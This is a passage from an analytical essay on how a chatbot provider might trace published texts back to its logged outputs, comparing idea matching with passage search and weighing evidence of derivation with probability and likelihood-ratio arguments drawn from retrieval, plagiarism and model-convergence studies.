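The newspaper column mentions neither the library nor the bus stops, so it doesn't match the first form, but it does match the second. The bicycle plan doesn't match until the third form, which an article about overdue library books would also match. The fourth form matches a large part of psychology. Each successive form matches more retellings, but also more texts that have nothing to do with the log.

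StructSim made errors of the second kind. It did worst on triples in which only the implementation differed, and Yang and colleagues found that it had often assigned all three implementations to the same concept. They suggest using concepts at several levels, so that a system can compare ideas broadly or in detail.

The 5% cut-off would cause more problems in a provider's log. Among 220 ideas for a measuring cup, the closest 5% of pairs are probably quite similar. In a log where one answer in a thousand is about libraries, only one pair in a million consists of two library answers. The closest 5% of all pairs would include many that share only a vague theme, so the concepts would be far too broad. A provider would need a much stricter cut-off, and perhaps a different one for each subject.

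A fixed list of general categories doesn't solve the problem either. The winning team in the story competition also tried describing plots with the narrative functions of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who identified recurring steps in folk tales. This method was right in at most 63% of cases. A provider also can't expect people to agree on the right level. When Hatzel and colleagues asked annotators which aspects had decided their judgment, agreement was close to chance for theme and course of action, and only slightly better for outcome.

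One solution is to store each idea at several levels of detail and report the most specific level that matches. This requires the extractor to choose the same levels for both texts, but it may describe an idea concretely when the source is a long answer full of objects and places, and more generally when the source is a one-sentence retelling. Comparing every version of an idea from one text with every version from the other would catch such cases but create more chances for a false match.

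## Does idea matching survive retelling better than passage matching?

The case for idea matching has three premises:

1. A retelling preserves the source's ideas better than its wording.
2. Extraction produces comparable ideas from the source and the retelling.
3. Comparing those ideas separates the true source from other texts on the same topic.

If all three hold, idea matching should find more sources than passage matching at the same false positive rate.

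The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. The first premise compares ideas with wording, but only BM25 depends on wording. A passage embedding also represents meaning, so if a good one still ranks the source near the top after a retelling, extracting ideas adds little. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that current passage search often misses the sources of retellings. It also needs a first-stage search that puts the source on the shortlist.

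### What people remember of a source

People who have forgotten the name of a book or film often describe it on internet forums to find it again, in what search researchers call tip-of-the-tongue requests. In *Decomposing Complex Queries for Tip-of-the-tongue Retrieval*, Lin, Lo and colleagues (2023) collected 14,441 requests from the book site Goodreads for which other members had identified the book. On average, 19% of the words in a request also occurred in the book's description, compared with 41–58% in six ordinary search datasets. Some of this gap isn't due to memory, because the requesters had read the book, not its description.

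The best objection to the first premise is that people forget the ideas too and remember mainly the topic. Fris, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SciToT*, analysed 51 real requests for help finding a scientific paper. The topic appeared in 93.1% of them, but only 38.2% mentioned a method, 35.3% a specific claim and 28.4% a result. A remembered term or phrase appeared in 19.6%, so people did remember claims better than wording. Still, about two thirds of the requests contained no specific claim for a proposition matcher to compare.

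A retelling probably contains more claims than a request, because a columnist who uses an idea has to state it, while someone looking for a paper can just give its topic. The column about brollies makes two claims in 23 words.

Even without a clear claim, a few remembered details can identify a source. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) quotes a request for an old black-and-white film in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle. The film was *Another Fine Mess*. Plenty of old comedies have chases, costumes or bicycles, but probably very few have all three in one scene. Other requests contain false memories. One of Lin and colleagues' requesters remembered a title like "Social Graces" or "Society Graces", but the book was *Social Crimes*.

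Machine paraphrases are a poor test of the first premise because they keep so much of the original wording. In an experiment in *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), GPT-5.4 reworded sentences of 20 to 50 words with instructions to avoid direct plagiarism. Search tools then looked for each sentence's source among 10,000 documents. Infini-gram, which matches exact sequences of words, still ranked the right document first 65.5% of the time. SoftMatcha, which also accepts words with similar meanings, did so 74.5% of the time, and its successor did 9.8 points better.

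### Whether extraction produces comparable ideas

*IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written ideas, provides some support for the second premise. The detector extracts an outline of a document's ideas, then paraphrases it to remove wording that might reveal the author. The paraphrased outlines shared fewer than 1% of their five-word sequences with the documents, but 99.2% of the original outline items were still closer to their own paraphrase than to any other. The average cosine similarity between an outline and its paraphrase was 0.93, compared with 0.39 for the outline of a different document.

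Short statements of ideas evidently remain easy to match after a machine has reworded them. But the experiment paraphrased the finished outline, so the extractor never had to work on a retelling. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the extractor would find the same ideas in a retold text.

Memory research comes closer to the real task. In a story-recall test, a scorer checks which details of a story a person mentioned, which amounts to calculating output coverage by hand. Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o do this for 28 people, half of them with mild cognitive impairment. The model's scores correlated at about 0.65 with those of human raters for both immediate and delayed recall, so they account for only about 43% of the variation in the human scores.

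Embeddings gave a similar result in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025). The best free model, LaBSE, reached a consistency of 0.62 with human scores. Some other automated methods have reached correlations of about 0.99, but those methods mostly used passages of around 60 words, according to the published version of the study.

Current models would probably score recall better than GPT-4o did, but these experiments all gave the scorer the right story. Two scorers can agree on a total while crediting different details, so even a high correlation wouldn't show that the individual matches were right.

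### Recognising disguised copies

The most relevant evidence on the third premise comes from *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), which studied whether research ideas from language models were new. Thirteen experts examined 50 AI-written documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of them on the experts' own topics, and the other 14 were published examples from two earlier projects. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source.

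The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the whole method corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works. One document that scored 5 used a "resonance graph" for what the earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and its other steps also had counterparts.

For each score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the supposed source's authors to check it. The authors confirmed seven 5s and five 4s, or 24% of the 50 documents. Including six cases in which the authors were unreachable, the share was 36%. The published totals imply that the authors lowered another six scores to 2 or 3. So a third of the 18 accusations that authors reviewed fell below the threshold, even though experts in the field had made them. The authors weren't neutral judges, since they may have been quick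 to recognise their own work.

Gupta and Pruthi then tested automatic detectors on 480 deliberate copies. They selected 40 papers on each of 12 topics and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a research proposal that would escape detection. Two language models tried to recognise the copies under three conditions:

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proposal and its true source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
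| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

In the search condition, the model wrote queries about the proposal's content, collected up to 50 papers over at most five rounds, and compared the proposal with the most relevant ones. If each model recognised a source it had found as reliably as one the researchers supplied, then Claude found the source for about 58% of the proposals (51.3/88.8) and GPT-4o for about 77% (68.5/89.0). Failed searches would then account for 37.5 points of Claude's shortfall from 100% and failed recognition for 11.2, compared with 20.5 and 11.0 for GPT-4o. Gupta and Pruthi also conclude that finding candidate sources is the bottleneck.

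GPT-4o had written the copies, which may explain why it could name so many sources from memory. A provider can't rely on this, because a model doesn't normally retain its individual answers to users.

Gupta and Pruthi submitted 36 copies to two existing services, and neither service found any of them. Turnitin is a commercial plagiarism checker that matches text. OpenScholar searches 237 million passage embeddings from 45 million papers and also uses keywords. OpenScholar's failure is limited evidence against passage matching because the system is designed to answer questions about scientific literature and returns only a few papers. When Gupta and Pruthi gave it the documents that experts had flagged, it listed four or five papers for each and included the true source once. A source ranked twentieth would have counted as a failure in this test, even though a provider's shortlist would have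 included it.

### The missing false positives

All 480 proposals were copies, so the results can't give a false positive rate. That rate matters for the third premise, which is about separating the source from other texts on the same topic. A model that recognised 89% of copies might also have flagged many original proposals. To check this, Gupta and Pruthi would have had to pair original proposals with the most similar earlier papers.

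PAN, an annual series of competitions on analysing the origin of texts, has begun to include such cases. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) describes 100,000 pairs of documents, of which 25% involve no plagiarism. In most of that 25%, a language model has paraphrased some paragraphs without using the other document, so a system that only detects AI wording will wrongly flag them as plagiarism. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes plans to add a search task in which a system must find all of a document's sources or decide that it has none. Some documents merge several sources, and others spread one source over several paragraphs. This design could measure hit rates and false positives together, although machines write the copies.

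Hatzel and colleagues organised a competition to compare stories that were not retellings of one another. For example, a system had to recognise that a story about a stranger returning a lost purse is more like one about a stranger returning a lost ring than one about an owner finding a lost backpack. An embedding model designed to focus on plots, story-emb, was right in 63.25% of cases, while the general-purpose model it builds on was right in 66.75%. This is weak evidence about plot-based matching in general, because the organisers had used story-emb to select stories that it could not easily tell apart. Without this filter, ordinary language models had done very well.

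Hatzel and colleagues also mention two earlier collections that would suit a provenance test better. One contains summaries of the same story from different language versions of Wikipedia, and the other contains known retellings. The test could use one version of a story to search for another, with different stories of the same genre as controls.

### How edits affect a claim search

Finding the source is the bottleneck, so it matters how much a retelling harms the first-stage search. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, studied a similar problem in fact-checking. People often change a false claim when they repeat it online, and fact-checkers want to match each new version to an existing fact-check.

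The team had GPT-4o edit tweets that had known fact-checks. It introduced typing errors, negations or capital letters, replaced names, rewrote the claim freely, or put it into another dialect of English. The table shows how much search quality changed, in points out of 100, when the search used an edited tweet instead of the original. Search quality is higher when the right fact-check appears nearer the top of the first 20 results. The figures for typing errors, names and rewrites are for the heaviest edits.

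| Edit | Fact-checks searched | BM25 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NV-Embed-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing errors | Short statements | −15.0 | −8.4 | 0.0 |
| Typing errors | Full articles | −11.9 | −11.2 | −3.0 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Short statements | −5.0 | −8.5 | −0.9 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Full articles | −11.1 | −8.6 | −3.4 |
| Free rewriting | Short statements | −0.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Free rewriting | Full articles | −2.1 | −9.2 | −2.6 |
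| All names replaced | Short statements | −12.4 | −9.8 | −0.3 |
| All names replaced | Full articles | −19.2 | −3.7 | −13.0 |

The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 is popular because it runs quickly. NV-Embed-v2 is much larger and builds on a language model with seven billion parameters. Magomere and colleagues suggest that the larger model can represent more of a text's meaning and was trained on more varied writing, including social media. This would explain why rewriting hardly affected it.

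But rewriting also hurt BM25 very little, and BM25 can't recognise synonyms, so the rewritten tweets must have kept most of the important words. Magomere and colleagues think rewriting can even help a search by adding related words to the query. The edits may also have been too mild, because GPT-4o checked its own edits and rejected about 44% of those that people considered valid. If it tended to reject the boldest ones, the surviving edits were easier to match than what real users write.

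Replacing names was the only edit that seriously harmed the strongest model, and only when it searched full articles. Magomere and colleagues tried to repair the damage by having a reranking model compare the first 50 results more closely and reorder them, but NV-Embed-v2 still lost 11.7 points and BM25 lost 19.1. A reranker can't recover a fact-check that ranked 51st or lower, and they suspect that some edits also make the reranker less accurate. In one case, tweets with a single negation, reranking lowered NV-Embed-v2's results on short fact-checks by 8.2 points.

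People who retell a text often change or drop the names, so this weakness matters for a provenance search. If a logged answer proposes the umbrella scheme for Leeds and a columnist proposes it for Cardiff, the search could favour other answers because they mention Cardiff. An extractor could replace both names with "a city", but the search might then match more unrelated proposals.

Magomere and colleagues also tested a simple form of extraction, in which GPT-4o rewrote each edited tweet as a claim in standard form before the search. This helped a small embedding model but made little difference to NV-Embed-v2, a stronger one. For tweets with replaced names, the small model's score on short fact-checks rose from 66 to 75, while NV-Embed-v2 scored 97 with or without the rewriting. On 721 claims from other sources, the small model improved from 52.5 to 58.0 and NV-Embed-v2 from 64.0 to 64.6.

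That result counts against the fourth premise, at least for short claims. The tweets averaged about 40 words, so extraction had no long passage to break up. A provider's extractor might help more with a chatbot answer of several hundred words that contains one borrowed idea.

### Finding a source from a vague memory

Tip-of-the-tongue requests are harder than edited tweets and closer to retellings. Three studies used them to compare BM25 with embeddings:

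| What people were looking for | Who wrote the requests | Texts searched | Success means | BM25 | Embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books | People | 14,441 | In the first 100 | 22.5% | 61.3% (Contriever) |
| Films, people, places and other subjects | People (52%) and language models (48%) | 6.4 million | In the first 1,000 | 48.6% | 55.0% (bge-m3) |
| Scientific papers | A language model | About 20,000 per field | In the first 100 | 37.1% | 91.4% (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B) |

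Embeddings found more of the targets each time, whereas BM25 had mostly done better on DIPPER's paraphrases, which kept more of the original words.

Fris and colleagues' result for scientific papers is the best evidence that one embedding per document, from a current model, can be enough. Searching with these embeddings ranked the right paper first for 65.3% of the requests and in the top ten for 82.5%, while BM25 placed it in the top ten for only 19.4%. However, the requests didn't come from people trying to recall a paper. One language model extracted the memory clues from each paper, and another turned them into a request. The model that extracted the clues also belongs to the same Qwen family as the embedding model, which may have helped. Each search covered only one field.

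The middle row of the table comes from the TREC competition, which Arguello and colleagues helped to run. In it, bge-m3 found slightly more of the targets than BM25 but tended to rank them lower. A run that combined BM25 with the language model gpt-oss found 76.4% of the targets, and the best system found 90.5%. These gains may not carry over to a provider's log. A language model can add a film's title to the search if it was trained on text about the film, but it has no such information about a private answer on umbrellas. The people who wrote the requests were also working from a film or photograph they had seen, rather than retelling the Wikipedia article that the search had to find.

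Lin and colleagues came closest to testing extraction on real human memories. They had GPT-3.5 pick out what each request said about the book's title, cover and publication date, and then searched for each clue separately. They added the scores to those from a search with the whole request. The right book appeared in the first five results for 28.4% of the requests, compared with 26.5% when they searched with the whole request alone. For the first 100 results, the figures were 63.1% and 61.3%.

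A gain of two points is small, and part of it came from comparing descriptions of covers with the actual pictures. Lin and colleagues didn't split the plot into propositions, as idea matching would. But their design is sensible for a provider, because it keeps the whole-passage search and adds the clues to it.

### When the description gets vaguer

*Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) tested how well a search works as a description loses detail. The system uses a language model to break a research idea into its problem, setting, mechanism and assumptions. It then searches the web and scholarly databases, follows citations, and has a model choose the five best matches from up to 60 papers.

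GPT-6 Astra wrote the test descriptions at three levels of difficulty. One target was a paper about mapping neighbourhoods. The easy description is a proposal to infer a neighbourhood's fuzzy edges from locations that residents contribute, and to show its core separately from places that only partly belong. The medium one is the question of whether a map could represent loose agreement about a place without one exact boundary. The hard one is only the idea that maps should allow for disagreement about where a neighbourhood begins and ends.

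The right paper was among the five results for 90% of the easy descriptions, 50% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones. With only ten descriptions per level, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, at roughly 55–100%, 19–81% and 3–56% respectively. The 90% includes successful reruns after technical failures. On the first attempts, the right paper appeared for only five of the ten easy descriptions.

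ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, a general research assistant, found seven, three and three of the targets. Yang, Tao and Huang credited one of those seven by convention, without observing a match. Gemini's equivalent found seven, three and one. Explicitly extracting the parts of an idea may have helped with the detailed descriptions, but it gave no visible advantage with the vaguest. The systems differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of extraction.

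Some failures on the hard level are unavoidable, because many papers could fit a description that general. Better extraction can't restore details that the description leaves out.

### Judging an idea without a log

Someone without access to the log can only judge whether an idea looks AI-generated. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, tested whether classifiers can tell AI ideas from human ones. They took 846 computer-science papers from before ChatGPT's release, extracted the research problem from each, and asked language models to propose solutions. Language models then summarised the human and AI ideas and repeatedly paraphrased the summaries, producing five successive stages.

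The classifiers' F1 scores fell by an average of 25.4 points between the first stage and the fifth, from about 84 to 59. Guessing would score about 50. BigBird, the best classifier at the first stage, fell from 92.3 to 63.2 when the team trained it separately for each stage, and T5 fell from 84.2 to 49.9. Paraphrases for non-experts were the hardest to classify, probably because they removed technical terms that had revealed the source. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had relied mainly on wording.

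The experiments in *IdeaLens* suggest that ideas carry some sign of their origin. When the researchers paraphrased the outlines, the commercial detector Pangram labelled almost every human document as AI, but *IdeaLens* still separated the human documents from the AI ones. However, the labels that defined each document as human or AI came from an earlier version of Pangram, so this result depends partly on how accurate that version was.

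The fall in Shahriar and colleagues' scores doesn't predict how often a log search would fail, because a log search doesn't depend on how human an idea looks, and five machine paraphrases are not the same as a human retelling.

### Passage search at its strongest

No published experiment appears to have compared idea matching with passage matching on human retellings of AI output at the same false positive rate. StructSim, for example, agreed closely with engineers, but the test used machine-written variants of machine-written ideas. A fair comparison would also need a stronger baseline than an older embedding model that represents each text as a single vector.

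A provider could build that baseline from standard parts. First, it would cut long outputs, and any long suspect passage, into overlapping chunks, such as 100-word windows that each start 50 words after the last. A 600-word answer produces 11 of these, and any stretch of up to 50 words lies entirely within at least one. Chunking makes a single borrowed idea in a long text easier to detect without extracting any ideas.

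Next, it would search the chunks with both BM25 and a current embedding model. A common way to combine the two lists uses only the ranks:

score = 1 / (60 + BM25 rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

A chunk in 3rd place on one list and 40th on the other scores 1/63 + 1/100, or about 0.026, while a chunk that is first on one list but missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The formula thus favours chunks that appear on both lists. Finally, a language model would compare the suspect passage with each of the top-scoring chunks and judge whether one derives from the other.

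Such a system would already compare ideas at the last step, so extraction is worthwhile only if it improves the shortlist enough to justify the extra step.

Idea matching could survive retelling better in cases like the umbrella answer. The sentence about trust mentions return rates but not umbrellas, so a chunk containing only that sentence misses half of the unusual combination. A longer chunk includes the umbrellas but also the library, the bus stops and perhaps part of an unrelated suggestion. A proposition can combine the two halves in one short sentence, such as "The return rates of lent umbrellas would show where people have lost trust," which no choice of chunk boundaries could produce.

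Extracted ideas are therefore probably most useful as an additional index beside the chunks, much as Lin and colleagues added clues to a whole-request search. I expect them to help most with retellings that keep one specific, unusual idea from a long answer. I expect little gain for close retellings, which good embeddings already find, or for very vague ones, which no search can find.

### An experiment that could decide the question

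To test this, researchers would need people to read chatbot answers and write about the same subjects days or weeks later, for their own purposes. A second group would write about the same subjects without reading the answers. The log should contain many other answers on each subject, because the search would be too easy if, for example, only one answer were about libraries.

The researchers would run the strong passage search with and without the index of extracted ideas, and set each system's threshold using the second group's texts as controls. They would need many controls, because even if none of 300 produces a match, the true false positive rate could still be about 1%. A provider that wanted a rate of one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 controls for the same assurance.

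The number of retellings matters too. Suppose 400 people each write one, and the two systems disagree on 80 of them. Only the idea index finds the source for 50 of those, and only the passage search finds it for the other 30. The idea index's hit rate is then five points higher, and if the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. A much smaller study could detect only a large advantage.

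Researchers could save money by using machine-simulated retellings to choose which systems to test on people. In the TREC competition, systems ranked similarly on machine-written and human-written requests. The rank correlations (1 means an identical order) were 0.85 for requests from a film forum and 0.74 for requests that people wrote after seeing a picture. The study should also record how often the source reached the shortlist, separately from how often the final judge accepted it. Otherwise, a poor result for idea matching could just mean that the source never reached the shortlist.

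## When a shared idea shows that a text came from the model

Suppose the provider searches with the newspaper column about brollies and finds the umbrella answer. It now knows that the two texts are similar, but it may also want to know about derivation and origination. Similarity means that the texts express some of the same ideas, which anyone can judge by comparing them. Derivation means that the column would have been different if the answer had never reached the columnist, directly or through other people. Origination means that the model was the first to produce the idea.

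A text can derive from an output that isn't original. Even if the idea of umbrella returns in the model's output came from an old planning journal, the columnist could still have learned about it from the model. The output could also have come first without influencing anyone, if the columnist thought of the same test independently a month later.

Four cases show how texts can be similar for other reasons:

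| What happened | Does the column derive from the output? | Did the model originate the idea? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model and the columnist both took the idea from an old article | No | No |
| The columnist thought of the idea independently | No | Possibly |
| The user described the idea in the prompt | Possibly | No |
| Someone pasted the finished column into the chatbot | No | No |

### Common sources and independent invention

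A shared idea can come from a common source, because models often repeat other people's ideas without naming them. Of the 12 AI-written research documents that Gupta and Pruthi confirmed as largely borrowed, five were examples that earlier projects had published to showcase their systems. The documents that copied a whole method had all passed an automatic check against existing papers. If a researcher read the original paper and wrote up a similar method, the text would match the AI document even if the researcher had never seen that document.

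Independent invention is also common, at least in science. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that discovery by several people working separately is the normal pattern, and that discoveries with a single discoverer need explaining. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. Merton thought the historical record understates the pattern, because scientists who learn that a rival has published often abandon their own work. The study can't show what share of all discoveries are multiple, since it included only multiple ones. But Merton's explanation, that people with the same knowledge and problems tend to reach the same solutions, applies to chatbots too, because a model has read much of what a columnist has read.

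### Ideas that came from the user

Users often bring the ideas themselves. According to the United Nations University summary *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, two thirds of writing tasks involve changing text that the user supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved fiction. One user had more than 30 conversations about Meredith Lexington, a Los Angeles news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. The user supplied the names, the time travel, the school and a magical scarf. If this user published the story, it would closely match dozens of logged outputs, but nearly every detail that made the match convincing would have come from the prompts. Some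 of the wording might still come from the model.

### What timestamps and stored prompts can settle

If the column appeared in print before the model wrote the umbrella answer, it can't derive from that answer. It could still derive from an earlier answer with the same idea, so the provider should look for the earliest match as well as the closest one. If the column appeared after the answer, the order is much weaker evidence, because the columnist may have written the draft weeks before publication.

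If a stored prompt contains the idea, the model didn't originate it. The idea's absence from the prompt is weaker evidence that the model did, because the user may have mentioned it in an earlier message or an uploaded file, or the chatbot may have found it on a web page. The provider therefore needs to check the whole conversation, including any documents the system retrieved. Even if the idea appears nowhere in that material, it may have been in the training data.

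Claiming origination means claiming that nobody wrote the idea down before the model did. No search can prove this, because a single older text would disprove it and the search could have missed one. Derivation concerns only what influenced one writer, so a provider has a better chance of establishing it.

### The chance of an accidental match

A large log will contain accidental matches even if each one is very unlikely. Let p be the probability that an unrelated output matches the column. The probability that it doesn't match is 1 − p, and the probability that none of N such outputs matches is (1 − p)^N, if they are independent. The chance of at least one accidental match is therefore

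1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

where pN is the expected number of accidental matches. If p is one in a billion and the log has a billion outputs, pN is 1 and the chance is about 63%. With ten billion outputs it is 99.995%. To keep it at 1% in a log of a billion, p would have to be about one in 100 billion. If each of the 2.5 billion daily messages in UNU's title received one answer, a single day's log would give a 92% chance at p = one in a billion.

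In practice, p varies greatly between ideas. Suppose 99 columns in 100 contain ideas that no unrelated output would match, and the hundredth contains an idea that one unrelated output in ten million would match. The average p is still one in a billion, but only 1% of the columns would now have an accidental match in a log of a billion outputs, and those columns would have about 100 matches each. A provider that finds 100 outputs with the same idea should therefore suspect that the idea is more common than it seems.

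### Ideas that are rare together

A distinctive combination is a set of ideas that are rarely found together, even if each is common alone. Suppose that each of three ideas appears in one output per thousand. If they are independent, all three appear together in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one output in a billion

so a log of a billion should contain about one accidental match. However, ideas about the same subject are seldom independent. The general formula uses conditional probabilities:

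P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If the second idea appears in a tenth of the outputs that contain the first, and the third appears in a tenth of the outputs that contain both, then the share of outputs containing all three is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. The same log would then contain 10,000 accidental matches instead of one.

The umbrella example has this problem, so the column's total rarity weight of 14 overstated the evidence. That total corresponds to a frequency of one in 100 trillion, which assumes that counting returned umbrellas and using the returns to measure trust are independent. But an output that uses the returns to measure trust has to count them. In the same invented figures, ten in a billion outputs use the returns to measure trust, so the true frequency of the combination is one in 100 million.

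A provider can avoid the multiplication by counting the outputs that contain the whole combination. It should leave out any part that follows from another. For example, rain adds little to a combination that already includes umbrellas, but trust in the council is worth including because it is an unusual idea to pair with them.

### From a match to the odds of derivation

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports derivation:

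likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the passage is derived) / P(evidence, if it is not)

To get from this ratio to a conclusion, the provider also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds of derivation before it considers the evidence:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the only evidence is that the search found a match, the ratio is the hit rate divided by the chance of an accidental match. The table assumes a hit rate of 80% and a log of a billion outputs. Its last two columns give the probability that a matched passage derives from the log, depending on how many passages of its kind do.

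| p | Chance of an accidental match | Likelihood ratio | If 10% of passages are derived | If 0.1% are derived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 63% | 1.3 | 12% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% | 80 | 90% | 7% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.01% | 8,000 | 99.9% | 89% |

In the first row, a match is almost no evidence of derivation, because a passage that doesn't derive from the log is nearly as likely to match as one that does. In the second row, the conclusion depends on the prior odds. Given the same match, derivation is very likely for students who often use the chatbot but still unlikely for writers who hardly ever do.

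For the umbrella column, the provider can use more specific evidence to judge whether the columnist is more likely to have read the idea or to have thought of it independently. The match itself doesn't help, because ten logged outputs contain the idea and the column would match them either way.

Suppose the columnist has received 1,000 answers from the chatbot, drawn at random from the billion in the log. The chance that they include one of the ten is 10 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one in 100,000. Suppose also that one in ten columnists who had read the idea would write about it, compared with one in a million who hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1 / 0.000001, or 100,000. Multiplying this by the prior odds of about 1 to 100,000 gives even odds that the two texts are connected, although almost any reader would suspect a connection.

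The conclusion is very different if the log shows that the columnist's own account received the umbrella answer. The comparison is then between one in ten and one in a million, so the odds that the column was derived from that answer are 100,000 to 1. Knowing who received an output can help far more than a better comparison of the texts.

All of these numbers are invented, and the hardest one to estimate is how often people have the idea unaided. If one columnist in 10,000 would think of it, the odds fall from even to 1 in 100. But a columnist who writes about councils is more likely than a random user to have asked the chatbot about them, which raises the prior odds.

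### How similar the answers of different models are

The calculation also depends on how many users receive the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

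These figures make the models' ideas look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But a similarity of 0.8 is only modest evidence that two answers share an idea.

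Counting the ideas gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so this result alone doesn't show that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect answers from people for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

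Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with people's in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each already answered by several volunteers, and gave them to 23 open-weight models. The average similarity was 0.657 between two people's answers, 0.750 between two models' answers and 0.857 between two answers from one model. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett with the same finding for standard creativity tests. The evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's is fairly strong, but average similarity doesn't show what share of answers contain the same idea.

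### Details that only look distinctive

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four current models write 20,000 stories from bare requests such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Even if these details were independent, about one story in 15 would contain all three.

"Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the AI stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so a story about Elias the lighthouse keeper looks highly distinctive compared with human fiction. That makes it good evidence that some AI model was involved. But it is nearly useless for finding the conversation that produced the story, because a provider's log may contain thousands of similar ones. It also doesn't identify the provider, because all four companies' models write such stories. A provider should therefore measure how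 rare an idea is among AI outputs on the same subject as well as among human texts.

Research ideas can be similar in a looser way, by following the same template. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers themselves. The models share this tendency, but two proposals can both connect separate fields and have nothing else in common. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each be new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. A shared template is therefore weak evidence that a text was derived from a model's output.

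### Why rival models converge

One explanation is that the models learned from similar text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) started with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They trained it on about 950 general examples and a few dozen metaphors. When one of these metaphors compared time to a sandwich, the model still used a river in 48 of 100 metaphors about time. It picked up the sandwich comparison only after the training data repeated the example five to seven times. Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training mostly reveals and strengthens preferences the model already has.

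The lighthouse stories may have a different cause. Hamilton and Mimno found that the stories' typical words were rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, the one model in their study with public training data. The words were more common in the small datasets used late in training, though still far rarer than in the model's own stories. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models have probably learned from such data. Under either explanation, models from companies that never copied one another could give the same answer.

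### Which conversation, and which provider

When the same idea recurs across outputs, it affects attribution to a conversation and to a provider differently. If the umbrella idea appears in ten of a provider's logged outputs and the column surely derives from one of them, the provider is identified, but each output has only a 10% chance of being the source unless other evidence favours one. The closest match may be the wrong one, because a retelling can happen to resemble an output the columnist never saw.

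A provider can use the same odds formula to compare its own model with its rivals'. Suppose its model handles a quarter of all chatbot conversations, so the prior odds that a chatbot's text came from that model are 1 to 3. If the umbrella test appears equally often in every model's output, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 3. If it appears ten times as often in that model's output as in the others', the odds rise to 10 to 3, a probability of 77%.

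The provider can estimate these rates by running the logged prompt a few hundred times on its own model and on rival models. If the umbrella test appears in a third of the new answers, anyone who asked a similar question could have received it. If it never appears again, the logged answer was unusual.

But an unusual answer often comes from an unusual prompt. The time-travel story about Meredith Lexington would be easy to trace to one user's conversations, but it is distinctive because of what the user wrote. Evidence that identifies the conversation can therefore also be evidence that the idea did not come from the model.

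### Shared errors

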